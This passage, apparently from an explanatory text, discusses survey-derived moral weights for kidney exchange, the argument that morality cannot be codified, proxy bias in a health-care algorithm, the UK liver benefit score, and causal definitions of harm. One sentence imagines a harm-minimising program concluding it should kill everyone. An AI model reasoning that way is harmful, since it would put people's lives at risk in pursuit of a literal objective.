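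To turn the answers into weights, the researchers used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which treats each comparison as a contest and gives every contestant a score. If patient $i$ has score $p_i$ and patient $j$ has score $p_j$, the model says that the probability of someone choosing $i$ is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Suppose 100 people compare three patients, two at a time. 63 people prefer Ann to Bob, 72 prefer Ann to Cat, and 58 prefer Bob to Cat. Only the ratios between scores matter, so we can set Ann's score at 1. The model gives Bob about 0.57 and Cat about 0.40. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59 votes instead of 63, 72 and 58. The fit isn't perfect because only two scores can be adjusted to match three results.

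The real survey produced 8,092 answers. The table shows how often people chose each kind of patient and the score that the model assigned.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
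| 30 | frequent | cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The healthy 30-year-old's score is more than four times the next one, which means the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose her over the 30-year-old who has had cancer (1 ÷ 1.236 ≈ 0.81). It doesn't mean that people thought saving her was four times as important. The score would be the same whether the 81% found the choice agonising or obvious.

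Freedman and colleagues use the scores only as tie-breakers. Nobody in the survey compared two patients of one kind with three of another, so the answers couldn't justify giving up a transplant.

### What the scores do in an exchange

To see what difference the scores would make, the researchers simulated five years of an exchange in which pairs arrived and left every day. Each planned match had a 50% chance of falling through. They ran the simulation 20 times with the scores and 20 times without.

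The program matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. Without them, all eight kinds of patient had roughly that chance of a match. When the program used the scores, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one. So a rule that only breaks ties can greatly affect some patients' chances.

Almost all the effect fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood, the donor has type AB blood, or both. These pairs have too few possible matches, so they often compete for the same one. Other pairs usually find a match however the program breaks ties. A 70-year-old who drank heavily might therefore lose little if his blood type is AB, but a lot if it is O. The survey never mentioned blood type, and people who thought heavy drinkers should come second may not have wanted the penalty to depend on it. Freedman and colleagues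 do not say whether this effect counts for or against using the scores.

They also tested whether the sizes of the scores mattered by keeping the order of the eight profiles but replacing their scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993. The results hardly changed. As in the three-pair graph, only the order counts when two patients compete for one place.

The sizes of the scores can affect the choice when more patients are involved. Suppose one matching includes a patient from the top of the table and one from the bottom, while another includes two patients from the second row. The first pair has the higher total under the survey scores, 1.003 to 0.472, but the second pair has the higher total under evenly spaced scores, 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases evidently made little difference in the simulation, which is reassuring because the survey is much better evidence for the order of the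 scores than for their sizes. But in the American exchange, where points can outweigh a transplant, the size of a weight can matter a great deal.

The researchers present their work as a demonstration and don't recommend using these particular weights. For a real exchange, they would want to involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, and to give respondents expert advice, for example on the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. This advice would probably improve the answers, but respondents would still be choosing between two short lists of facts.

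### What people say when they explain their choices

In the survey, heavy drinking counted against patients more than a history of skin cancer did, but the answers don't show why. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about decisions of this kind and found at least two reasons. Some people worried that a patient who couldn't control her drinking wouldn't look after a new kidney. Others thought that a patient who had ignored warnings should bear some of the consequences. People with either reason would choose a light drinker over a heavy one, so their survey answers would be the same.

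The interviewees also used facts in ways that simple models can't represent. A common choice is a *linear model*, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \beta_1 \times \text{dependents} + \beta_2 \times \text{years waiting} + \beta_3 \times \text{years of life gained} + \dots$$

In this formula, a second child adds as much as the first. One interviewee rejected that, saying that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether one child or two are left behind. This person thought that having dependents should raise the score, but that the number of dependents shouldn't matter. A linear model fitted to this view would give the first child too little weight and the second too much. Ten of the 20 interviewees used cut-offs like this or other non-linear rules. Some took waiting time seriously only after about five years, because the interviewers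 had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

Sometimes the importance of one fact depended on another. Two people thought a patient's children mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough for that to be likely. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other respects. A linear model can produce this last pattern without any such dependence, because a fixed weight for waiting time will decide more cases when everything else is nearly equal.

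Programmers can deal with most of these problems, for example by replacing the number of dependents with a yes-or-no column or adding a column for having young children. Freedman and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each of the eight profiles its own score, so that drinking could matter more at one age than at another. But that approach quickly becomes impractical, because eight features with five values each would produce 390,625 profiles, too many for any survey to compare.

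The interviews also revealed doubts that a survey would have missed. In one comparison, patient A had one more dependent, would gain five more years of life and had a normal weight, while patient B had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. Fourteen people chose A and six chose B. A survey would count these as 20 equal votes, but across the interviews six people expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some wanted more information that might have changed their answers. Four changed their minds about what was relevant as they talked. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, then started using them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be.

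Many interviewees said that assigning weights came closest to describing how they had decided. When asked about the weights, they could say which facts mattered more but couldn't give precise numbers, whereas a model trained on their choices would calculate them to several decimal places.

Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of these habits are. People may also be wrong about their own reasons, or invent tidy ones when a researcher asks. Still, the interviews show that two people can give the same survey answers while disagreeing about what makes those answers right.

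### Answers that change

Anyone who learns weights from a survey also assumes that people would give the same answers on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to compare kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six of the comparisons in every session, changing the order of the patients and their features so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

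The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people. When nearly everyone agreed about a comparison, people repeated their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial comparisons, they gave a different answer 12 to 14% of the time, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. They changed their minds most when their other answers implied that the two patients were nearly equal.

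The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, surprisingly close to the roughly 73% for models of two different people. But some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the method, since even models of an imaginary person who followed one fixed set of rules in every session agreed only 89% of the time.

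Random mistakes in people's answers distort the sizes of the weights more than their order. Suppose 81% of people really prefer one patient to another, but everyone gives the opposite answer by accident 14% of the time. The survey would then show 72% in favour. In the Bradley-Terry model, the ratio of the two patients' weights would fall from about 4.3 to about 2.6, but the patients would stay in the same order. Freedman and colleagues found that the order was what mattered for breaking ties, so mistakes of this kind are manageable with enough respondents.

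Not every change is a mistake, though. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated comparison between 6 and 20% of the time, depending on how many facts favored opposite choices. Models trained on a single person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one, and for the least stable group they generally got worse over time.

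Some people in the study relied on fewer and fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what they really cared about. The program should follow their early answers if they were tired, and their later ones if they had thought it through. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that records of choices alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include why people changed.

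### People who would rather toss a coin

Most surveys also force people to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let one group of 62 people toss a coin to decide who got the kidney, while a second group of 60 had to pick a patient. Across 15 questions, the first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%.

If a researcher drops those 275 answers, the more popular patient in each pair gets 89% of the remaining votes. If she splits each one equally between the two patients, as a coin would on average, the more popular patient gets 77%. Neither method reproduces the 83% found in the group that had to choose. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the coin-tossers would have chosen the more popular patient when forced.

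People seem to differ in when they want to decide by coin toss. In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to each of 106 people who had chosen the coin at least once. A model in which people toss a coin when the patients seem about equally deserving was the best fit for 29 of them. For another 22, the best model was one in which they toss it when both patients seem highly deserving. Some people may want to avoid responsibility for a painful decision. One person whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed similarly hoped a computer could do the "cold math" and spare them the guilt.

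Forcing a choice can also exaggerate trivial differences. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most people tossed a coin when they could. Suppose that 95% choose the lighter drinker when forced to pick. The Bradley-Terry model would then give her a score 19 times as high as the other patient's. A program that used the scores to break ties would choose her every time, even though most respondents would have preferred to give the two patients an equal chance.

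This problem is fairly easy to fix, because a survey can offer a coin toss and a program can carry one out. Researchers can also repeat their questions, recruit a more representative sample and use models that allow for cut-offs. Some philosophers think a deeper problem would remain no matter how well researchers did all this.

### The argument that morality cannot be codified

Suppose the two type B patients in the three-pair graph are the same age, have the same health and drinking history, and joined the exchange on the same day. Last spring, the patient in pair 3 was about to receive a kidney, but the laboratory mislabelled her blood sample and the kidney went to somebody else. Many people would think this should count in her favour now. The program treats the two patients as equal because the file has no column for what happened to her.

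The programmer can add a column for patients who have missed a transplant through a hospital's mistake. But one such patient might later learn that the kidney she missed was diseased and that the man who received it nearly died. The mistake was just as careless, but it now seems to count much less in her favor, or not at all. The programmer could write an exception for diseased kidneys, but would eventually need another, as with Véliz's rule against making people cry.

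Cases like this support an argument that codes of rules can't capture morality, and that computers therefore can't replicate moral judgment. It combines ideas from the philosophers John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy with an argument that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made about autonomous weapons:

1. Whatever set of moral rules someone writes down, cases will turn up in which following them mechanically is wrong.
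2. Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem, because what a fact counts for depends on other facts, and there is no limit to which other facts may matter.
3. Judging such cases well therefore takes abilities that go beyond following rules, such as seeing that an unlisted fact is important.
4. Computer programs can only follow rules.
5. Therefore, computer programs can't replicate moral judgment.

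The main source for the premise about exceptions is McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), which is about virtue rather than computers. In McDowell's view, a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires, which resembles perception more than deduction. If she tried to write down everything she knew about how to behave, however subtle her code was, she would meet cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". This could happen even if she hadn't changed her mind, because the code would have failed to capture her view.

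People in those experiments gave different answers to the same question. This instability isn't evidence for McDowell's view, because his kind person would answer the question the same way every time, and her answers to different questions would still not follow from any formula.

Many people struggle to see how judgments can be rational without a formula behind them. McDowell replies with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. He does it perfectly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, he can't see that he has done anything different. Everything he wrote before was compatible with both ways of continuing, so his earlier success didn't prove that he had grasped the rule as his teacher did. Even in arithmetic, stating a rule doesn't guarantee that people will agree on what counts as following it. McDowell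 thinks that if we can still call it rational to continue a series, we shouldn't demand a firmer foundation for morality.

This is a good reply to the worry about rationality, but it doesn't show that morality has no formula. McDowell supports that claim mainly by saying how implausible he finds the alternative. *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a teaching handout, adds his point about hard cases, in which we run out of reasons and can only tell someone that he just doesn't see it. If morality were a code, we would be stuck only because we weren't clever enough to apply it. Someone who believes in codes could accept that, and say that people have failed to write a good one because they haven't tried for long enough or included enough detail.

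### Can a reason change sides?

Dancy's work gives a reason to think that greater length and detail wouldn't help. He holds that a fact counting in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but it may be no reason at all if you discover that he stole it from a library. This view is known as *particularism*. According to *Virtues and rules*, on some accounts of it all moral reasons have "reversible polarity".

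Other philosophers accept only part of Dancy's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* contrasts him with W. D. Ross, who thought that some considerations, such as having made a promise, always count in the same direction. Ross doubted that any exceptionless principle could tell us what to do overall when such considerations conflict. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity discusses a weaker form of particularism, on which some facts can change direction and others can't. This weaker form seems plausible for kidney matching. It is hard to think of a case in which relieving a patient's pain counts against a transplant, but her age can be irrelevant, such as when a 30-year-old has another illness that will kill her within a year.

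A linear model assumes that each feature always counts in the same direction and by the same amount, whatever else is true of the patient. Ross would accept the constant direction but not the constant amount, so one can doubt this assumption without being a particularist.

McDowell raises a further difficulty for weights. He thinks that when a brave person stays to help somebody in danger, her reasons for staying silence the risk to herself, so that for the moment it is no reason to run away at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. Something similar may be true when a rich patient offers to pay for a new hospital wing if he gets the next kidney. Hospitals normally have good reason to want money, but here the offer should count for nothing. If a program gave donations even the smallest weight, they would break ties between patients. Donations should never count in matching kidneys,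 so the programmer can leave them out. It is harder for her to handle a fact that usually matters and should count for nothing only in circumstances she hasn't foreseen.

The premises about judgment and computers come mainly from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. They point out that philosophers who disagree about nearly everything else accept that morality requires judgment. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions, and a follower of Kant needs judgment to describe what she is doing before she can test whether everyone could act that way. This makes the argument stronger, because people who reject Dancy's view can still accept it. Purves and his colleagues argue that judgment depends on abilities such as moral imagination and seeing certain facts as moral considerations, which they think robots can't have.

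### Learned models

The weakest premise is that computer programs can only follow rules. Programs do carry out instructions, but those instructions needn't be moral rules. A neural network trained on thousands of human judgments multiplies and adds numbers, and it may contain nothing that resembles "prefer the young" or "ignore a mistake that did no harm". McDowell's argument applies to codes that a person could write down and apply. It doesn't rule out that some computation, perhaps a very complicated one, could give the same answers as a kind person.

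Freedman and colleagues distinguish three ways of designing a moral program, and the codifiability argument affects them differently. A *top-down* design applies a general moral theory to the facts. The designer has to choose among theories that philosophers still dispute, and the theories are often too vague to program. They can also have disastrous results. A computer whose only rule was to minimise harm might conclude that it could prevent the most harm by killing everyone. The codifiability argument applies fully to this design.

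A *bottom-up* design learns from examples, as Alan Turing suggested in 1950 when he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. This avoids the objection that nobody can write the rules down, but the system may learn the wrong rule. If all the heavy drinkers in its examples had waited less than a year, it might learn to penalise short waits instead of heavy drinking. It would then do well on similar cases and badly on others, and its designers might struggle to find out why.

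Freedman and colleagues used a hybrid survey method, in which people decide in advance which facts may count and the program learns from their choices how much each one counts. This keeps out features such as race that most respondents would reject, though other features may still carry some of the same bias. It also makes the results easier to explain than those of a neural network. Keswani and colleagues suggest a different combination, in which a program follows a person's explicit rules and uses a linear model for cases the rules don't settle. They also recommend discussing the cases with people as well as recording their choices.

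As Freedman and colleagues say, hybrids work best where it is clear which features are morally relevant. That is probably true of kidney exchange for most patients, but nobody would think to list a fact like the mislabelled blood sample in advance.

A more powerful model wouldn't help if it had only the same columns to learn from. The two type B patients have identical entries, so any program that computes a score from the entries alone must give them the same score. This is true of a points table, a linear model or a neural network of any size, however many people answer the survey. A program could tell the patients apart only if someone recorded the difference, in a new column or perhaps in a note that the program could read.

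### What more answers would not reveal

More data would still solve several of the problems with surveys. Surveying a larger and more varied group would make the scores more representative. Repeating questions would show which answers are stable, and offering a coin toss would show when people don't want to choose. Enough comparisons would also reveal cut-offs and cases where the weight of one fact depends on another.

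More answers to the same questions wouldn't reveal *why* a fact counts. Suppose one respondent thinks that heavy drinkers will damage their new kidneys, and another thinks that they deserve to come second. Both could give the same answers to all 28 comparisons. But if a patient used to drink heavily and doctors are confident that her new kidney will do as well as anyone's, the first respondent no longer has a reason to put her second, while the other still does. A survey could include this case to separate the two views, or an interviewer could ask, but someone would first have to suspect that respondents had different reasons.

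A survey can also fail to show when a fact stops mattering. People choose a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old partly because they expect the younger patient to live longer. If the survey never includes a 30-year-old with a fatal illness, it contains no evidence of how people would judge that case, and a model trained on it may rank her above a healthy 70-year-old who would live for another ten years. A million more answers about healthy 30-year-olds wouldn't correct the model, but a few hundred about this case would be enough once somebody thought to include it.

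Noticing a factor that nobody listed is harder still, because no particular question is missing from the survey. People have done this in kidney exchange. In 2015, as Freedman and colleagues mention, the American network proposed taking account of failed exchanges, in which a donor had given a kidney but their own patient had never received one. Someone had presumably come across such a case, seen that it was unfair and asked for the rules to reflect it. A program that learned only from the columns already in the data couldn't have made that proposal.

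People miss things too. A committee with only the same file would also treat the two type B patients as equals, and respondents who spend 15 seconds on a choice use little of the sensitivity McDowell describes. The codifiability argument shows that any list of features will sometimes lead to the wrong choice, but not that people without a list would choose wrongly less often. They might well have favourites or forget someone. When the weights only break ties, they can't reduce the number of transplants in that round, which limits the harm a bad weight can do.

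But a committee member can ask whether there is anything else she should know about the patients. If she calls the hospital, she may hear about the blood sample.

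## Representing need, benefit and harm

A committee member who calls a hospital about a patient will probably ask how ill the patient is (need), how much a transplant would help (benefit), and whether it could leave anyone worse off (harm). *Need* is how badly off someone is without help. *Benefit* is how much she gains from help. *Harm* is being made worse off than some baseline, such as how she would have been if nobody had acted.

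Need and benefit can favour different people. Suppose a 70-year-old will live for about one more year without a transplant and four with one, while a 35-year-old will live for about ten years without a transplant and thirty with one. The older patient has the greater need, because she will die sooner without help. The younger patient would benefit more, because he would gain twenty years and she would gain three. A living donor, who is healthy now, risks harm from the operation.

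To represent a person's need, a program has to predict only how she will do without help. To represent benefit, it also has to predict how she will do with help. Harm is harder to represent because it depends on what would have happened to the same individual if someone had acted differently, which nobody ever observes.

The kidney-matching program does not represent need, benefit or harm. An arrow in its graph means only that a transplant is possible. The American system gives points for time spent waiting, but two people who have waited equally long can be in very different health.

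### Spending as a stand-in for illness

American health systems use programs to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program. It was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost seemed a sensible proxy for need because sicker people usually cost more to treat.

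The researchers obtained the scores of about 50,000 patients at a large hospital and compared Black and White patients with the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, whereas the two groups would have been about equally ill if the score had measured need. At the score that automatically put patients forward for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

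The reason was that Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so its developers could have checked those predictions carefully without noticing anything wrong. They had also left race out of the program's data, but this didn't prevent the bias because it came from the quantity they had chosen to predict.

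To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated giving places to sicker Black patients instead of healthier White ones until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. Black patients' share of places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new versions of the program on the same records. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the program predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Black patients were still sicker than other patients with the same score, but the gap was 84% smaller. The original figures came from patients treated between 2013 and 2015, so they don't show how biased such programs are in 2026.

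The number of diagnosed illnesses a patient has is a closer proxy for need than spending is, but it is still a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have an undiagnosed condition, and a simple count gives mild asthma the same weight as heart failure.

### Benefit with a five-year limit

The United Kingdom's scheme for allocating livers from deceased donors is designed to measure benefit. Before March 2018, a liver went to a transplant centre in the donor's region, and the centre chose a patient mainly by need. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models behind the new national scheme. One predicts how long a patient will survive on the waiting list, and the other predicts how long she will survive after a transplant. The second prediction minus the first is her *Transplant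 Benefit Score*. When a liver becomes available, most adult patients are ranked by this score, and the one with the highest score gets the first offer.

However, both predictions stop after five years. The score can be written as

$$\text{score} = \int_0^5 S_{\text{with}}(t)\,dt - \int_0^5 S_{\text{without}}(t)\,dt$$

where $S(t)$ is the probability that the patient is still alive after $t$ years, with or without the transplant. Each integral gives the average number of years that she would live during the next five. A patient who would live for forty years with a new liver therefore gets no more credit than one who would live for exactly five.

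The following invented figures show how this can put a younger patient second.

| Patient | Years lived in the next five, without transplant | Years lived in the next five, with transplant | Score | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 30 years |
| Aged 60 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 13 years |

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the figure for survival with a transplant hardly varies. About 85% of patients survive for five years after the operation, so most groups can expect to live for about 4.5 of those years. Although the score was designed to measure benefit, it therefore mostly measures need, meaning how long a patient would live without a transplant.

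The score could also favour older patients who were less ill. This is harder to defend than the earlier result, which might be justified by the reasonable aim of helping whoever would die first. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by patient charities, quotes a 2024 study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. The study found that the predicted benefit was greater for some older patients than for many younger patients with severe disease, even when the older patients weren't ill enough to meet the minimum criteria for joining the list. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could never score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

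The developers chose five years because data for that period were readily available and data from longer follow-up were not. In 2015, a patient group had warned them that the limit would undervalue the years that younger patients could gain.

Another fault affected patients with liver cancer. The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sources of data. As a result, the score predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. During most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

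Despite these faults, the scheme may well have saved lives overall. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell in its first two years, while survival after transplants didn't get worse. Narayanan and colleagues suspect this was because the score assessed need better than the old system did, or because livers could now go to very ill patients in other regions. The later record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 10 to 11% of patients who joined the list before the scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, compared with 6 to 12% since, depending on the year.

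NHS Blood and Transplant updated the statistical estimates in October 2022 to try to correct the fault affecting cancer patients, but kept the five-year limit. In their April 2025 statement, the charities asked the organisation to consider quality of life and any survival gained beyond five years. One patient described itching so constant that she could hardly sleep, work or get dressed. Her case shows that predicted survival is only a proxy for need, because someone can be very badly off without being close to death.

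A draft review of the scheme proposed a score based on need that would include quality of life and no longer use unadjusted age. PSC Support, a charity for people with a disease of the bile ducts, welcomed these proposals in September 2025, along with a right of appeal and a tool for calculating scores. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work to implement it would follow. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the way to match livers to patients.

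Without the five-year limit, the score would cover a patient's whole lifetime, which would require forecasts decades ahead and strongly favour the young. An American proposal to rank kidney patients by expected years gained would also strongly favour them. People would still have to decide how far a large benefit should outweigh an urgent need.

### Two treatments that save the same number

An average benefit can conceal harm to some people. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) show this in *Counterfactual harm* with an example of two treatments for a disease. Without treatment, half of patients recover and half die. Treatment A cures 60% of those who would otherwise die and harms no one. Treatment B cures 80% of all patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that doctors can't foresee. The allergy is as common among patients who would have recovered untreated as among those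 who would have died.

For every 100 patients, the results are as follows.

| Treatment | The 50 who would recover untreated | The 50 who would die untreated | Total who survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 live | 30 live, 20 die | 80 |
| B | 40 live, 10 die | 40 live, 10 die | 80 |

Both treatments save 80 patients, but B kills ten who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues want a definition that captures this difference. They start from the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. They turn this into a number by comparing how well off she is after action $a$, written $U_a$, with how well off the same person would have been after a baseline action $\bar a$:

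$$\text{expected harm} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ U_{\bar a} - U_a)\big]$$

$$\text{expected benefit} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ U_a - U_{\bar a})\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all patients. The maximum keeps gains and losses separate, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss. If survival counts as 1, death counts as 0 and the baseline is no treatment, A has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3. B has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Subtracting harm from benefit gives 0.3 for both, the rise in survival from 50% to 80%.

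Even a very large trial of the two treatments could not reveal the difference if it recorded only who lived and who died, because no patient can be observed both with and without treatment. It would find that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with either treatment. Those rates would be the same whether the allergy affected only people who would have died untreated or only people who would have recovered. In the first case, B would harm no one. In the second, for every 100 patients treated, B would kill 20 who would have recovered and save all 50 who would have died.

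Researchers need a *causal model* to tell these possibilities apart. Such a model describes how a patient's characteristics and treatment together produce the outcome. In this example, it would have to include who is allergic to B and who could fight off the disease unaided. Outcome rates alone can only give a range for how much harm a treatment does.

Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer A. A patient might not share that preference, because she has an 80% chance of survival either way. It makes sense if killing someone who would have lived is worse than failing to save someone who was going to die. A programmer can express this view by giving the program a score to maximise:

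$$V = U_a - \lambda \times \text{harm}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the extra weight given to harm. If $\lambda$ is above zero, A scores higher in the original example. But the size of $\lambda$ can determine how many people die. Suppose the allergy affects only 15% of patients, so that B saves 85% and kills 7.5% who would have recovered. With $\lambda = 1$, B scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775 and A still scores 0.8, so the program chooses A, although five more patients in every hundred will die than with B. The formula makes this trade-off explicit, but someone still has to decide whether to accept it.

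A programmer could do without a causal model by telling the program to count a death after B as worse than a death after A, but only while B is the treatment that causes allergic deaths. If the manufacturers change the ingredients so that A causes allergic deaths and B doesn't, while both still save 80%, the program will go on choosing A, even after training on the new results. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly weak conditions, for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, some change in how outcomes come about would lead a program following it to choose needless harm. The proof doesn't show how often such changes happen in practice.

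They also applied their method to doses of aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia. In their model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and gave up only 2% of the improvement in symptoms. Trials can measure the improvement, but the figure for harm also depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have done without the drug.

### Worse off than what?

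The comparison between A and B depends on using no treatment as the baseline. If the baseline for each treatment is the other one, each harms 16 patients in 100. Of the 20 who die after A, 16 aren't allergic to B and would have survived with it. Of the 20 who die after B, 16 would have survived with A. These figures assume that the allergy is unrelated to whether A would work.

Critics of counterfactual definitions raise a related problem about failing to help. Suppose Alice considers giving Bob her golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Alice harmed him. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural baseline is for Alice to keep her own clubs. If she worked in a golf shop and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the baseline would be for her to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him.

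Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being as their baseline instead of an action. On their definition, an action harms someone if she ends up below the default level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused her to end up there instead of better off. Their example is a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is that the waiter gets one, so the customer harms him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the customer doesn't harm him.

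Beckers and colleagues object to baseline actions with the case of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a standard medicine. The patient has a very rare reaction that is far worse than her illness. The doctor has clearly harmed her by accident, but if the baseline is to follow the guidelines, the formula gives a harm of zero because the doctor followed them. Richens and colleagues answer that the baseline is only a point of comparison and needn't be what the doctor ought to do. To find out whether the medicine harmed the patient, they say, we should compare it with no medicine. That gives the right result, but someone has to know which comparison fits the question.

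The default level has difficulties too. Suppose Eve robs Bob, but wouldn't have dared if he had been holding one of Alice's golf clubs. Eve harmed Bob, so being robbed must put him below the default level. But he wouldn't have been robbed if Alice had given him a club, so the definition implies that Alice harmed him too. Richens and colleagues also criticise *Quantifying Harm* (2022) by Beckers and colleagues, which measures how much harm an action does. By that measure treatment A is harmful, because some patients who die after it would have lived with B.

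Neither group offers a general rule for choosing the baseline, and both regard the freedom to choose as an advantage. In kidney exchange, the choice affects whether the program harms the patient in pair 3 when it leaves her out because of the order of the file. She has lost nothing compared with having no exchange, but she has lost a one-half chance of a kidney compared with a fair lottery. For a donor who gives a kidney to her brother, the obvious baseline is keeping both kidneys, and by that standard the surgeon harms her body. She may still be better off overall if her brother's recovery matters enough to her. Whether her consent makes the operation acceptable is a separate question.

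### When something else would have caused the loss

Suppose a technician drops a donated kidney and ruins it. If he hadn't, the van carrying it to the patient would have crashed an hour later and ruined it anyway. Most people would say that the technician harmed the patient, but she is no worse off than she would otherwise have been, so we would find no harm if we simply compared the two outcomes. Philosophers call such cases *pre-emption*, because one cause acts before another can.

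Beckers and colleagues deal with pre-emption by using a more elaborate test of causation, which lets us hold some facts as they actually were while we imagine that the action didn't happen. The crash didn't actually ruin the kidney, because it was already ruined. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that the technician didn't drop the kidney, it reaches the patient, so dropping it caused her loss. Richens and colleagues get the same answer by measuring harm along only some of the paths from the action to the outcome. They would leave out the path on which dropping the kidney prevented the crash from ruining it.

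Each group objects to the other's solution. Beckers and colleagues complain that Richens and colleagues give no principled way to choose the paths, so a modeller could adjust them to get the answer she wants. Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which the test of causation seems to count too much as harm. An officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried to save him, a second sniper would have shot him instead, so the officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed that the second sniper didn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so by the definition the officer harmed him.

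Richens and colleagues also defend the freedom to choose paths with two stories. In one, a thief steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents a more skilful thief from stealing two. In the other, a captor is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice can't rescue Bob, so she shoots him to give him a painless death. Many people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that Alice didn't. Yet the two causal models are identical except for their labels, just as the same graph can represent either kidneys or holiday homes. A formula that uses only the model must give the same answer for both stories, so someone has to specify whether to count the worse outcome that the action prevented.

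Beckers and colleagues handle prevention differently, by distinguishing harm from *strict harm*. They imagine a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver. The car harms him, but not strictly, because he would have been hurt more badly if it had done nothing. The driver objects that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If that is true and the model includes alerting him as an option, the car strictly harmed him. The definition makes clear what the disagreement is about, but it doesn't determine which options belong in the model.

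### Wrong targets and missing understanding

Suppose a future matching program correctly predicts need, benefit and harm for every patient and donor, but does not understand its symbols. If people have chosen the right target and baseline, this lack of understanding might not make patients worse off, because the program will rank them as a doctor with the same forecasts and rules would.

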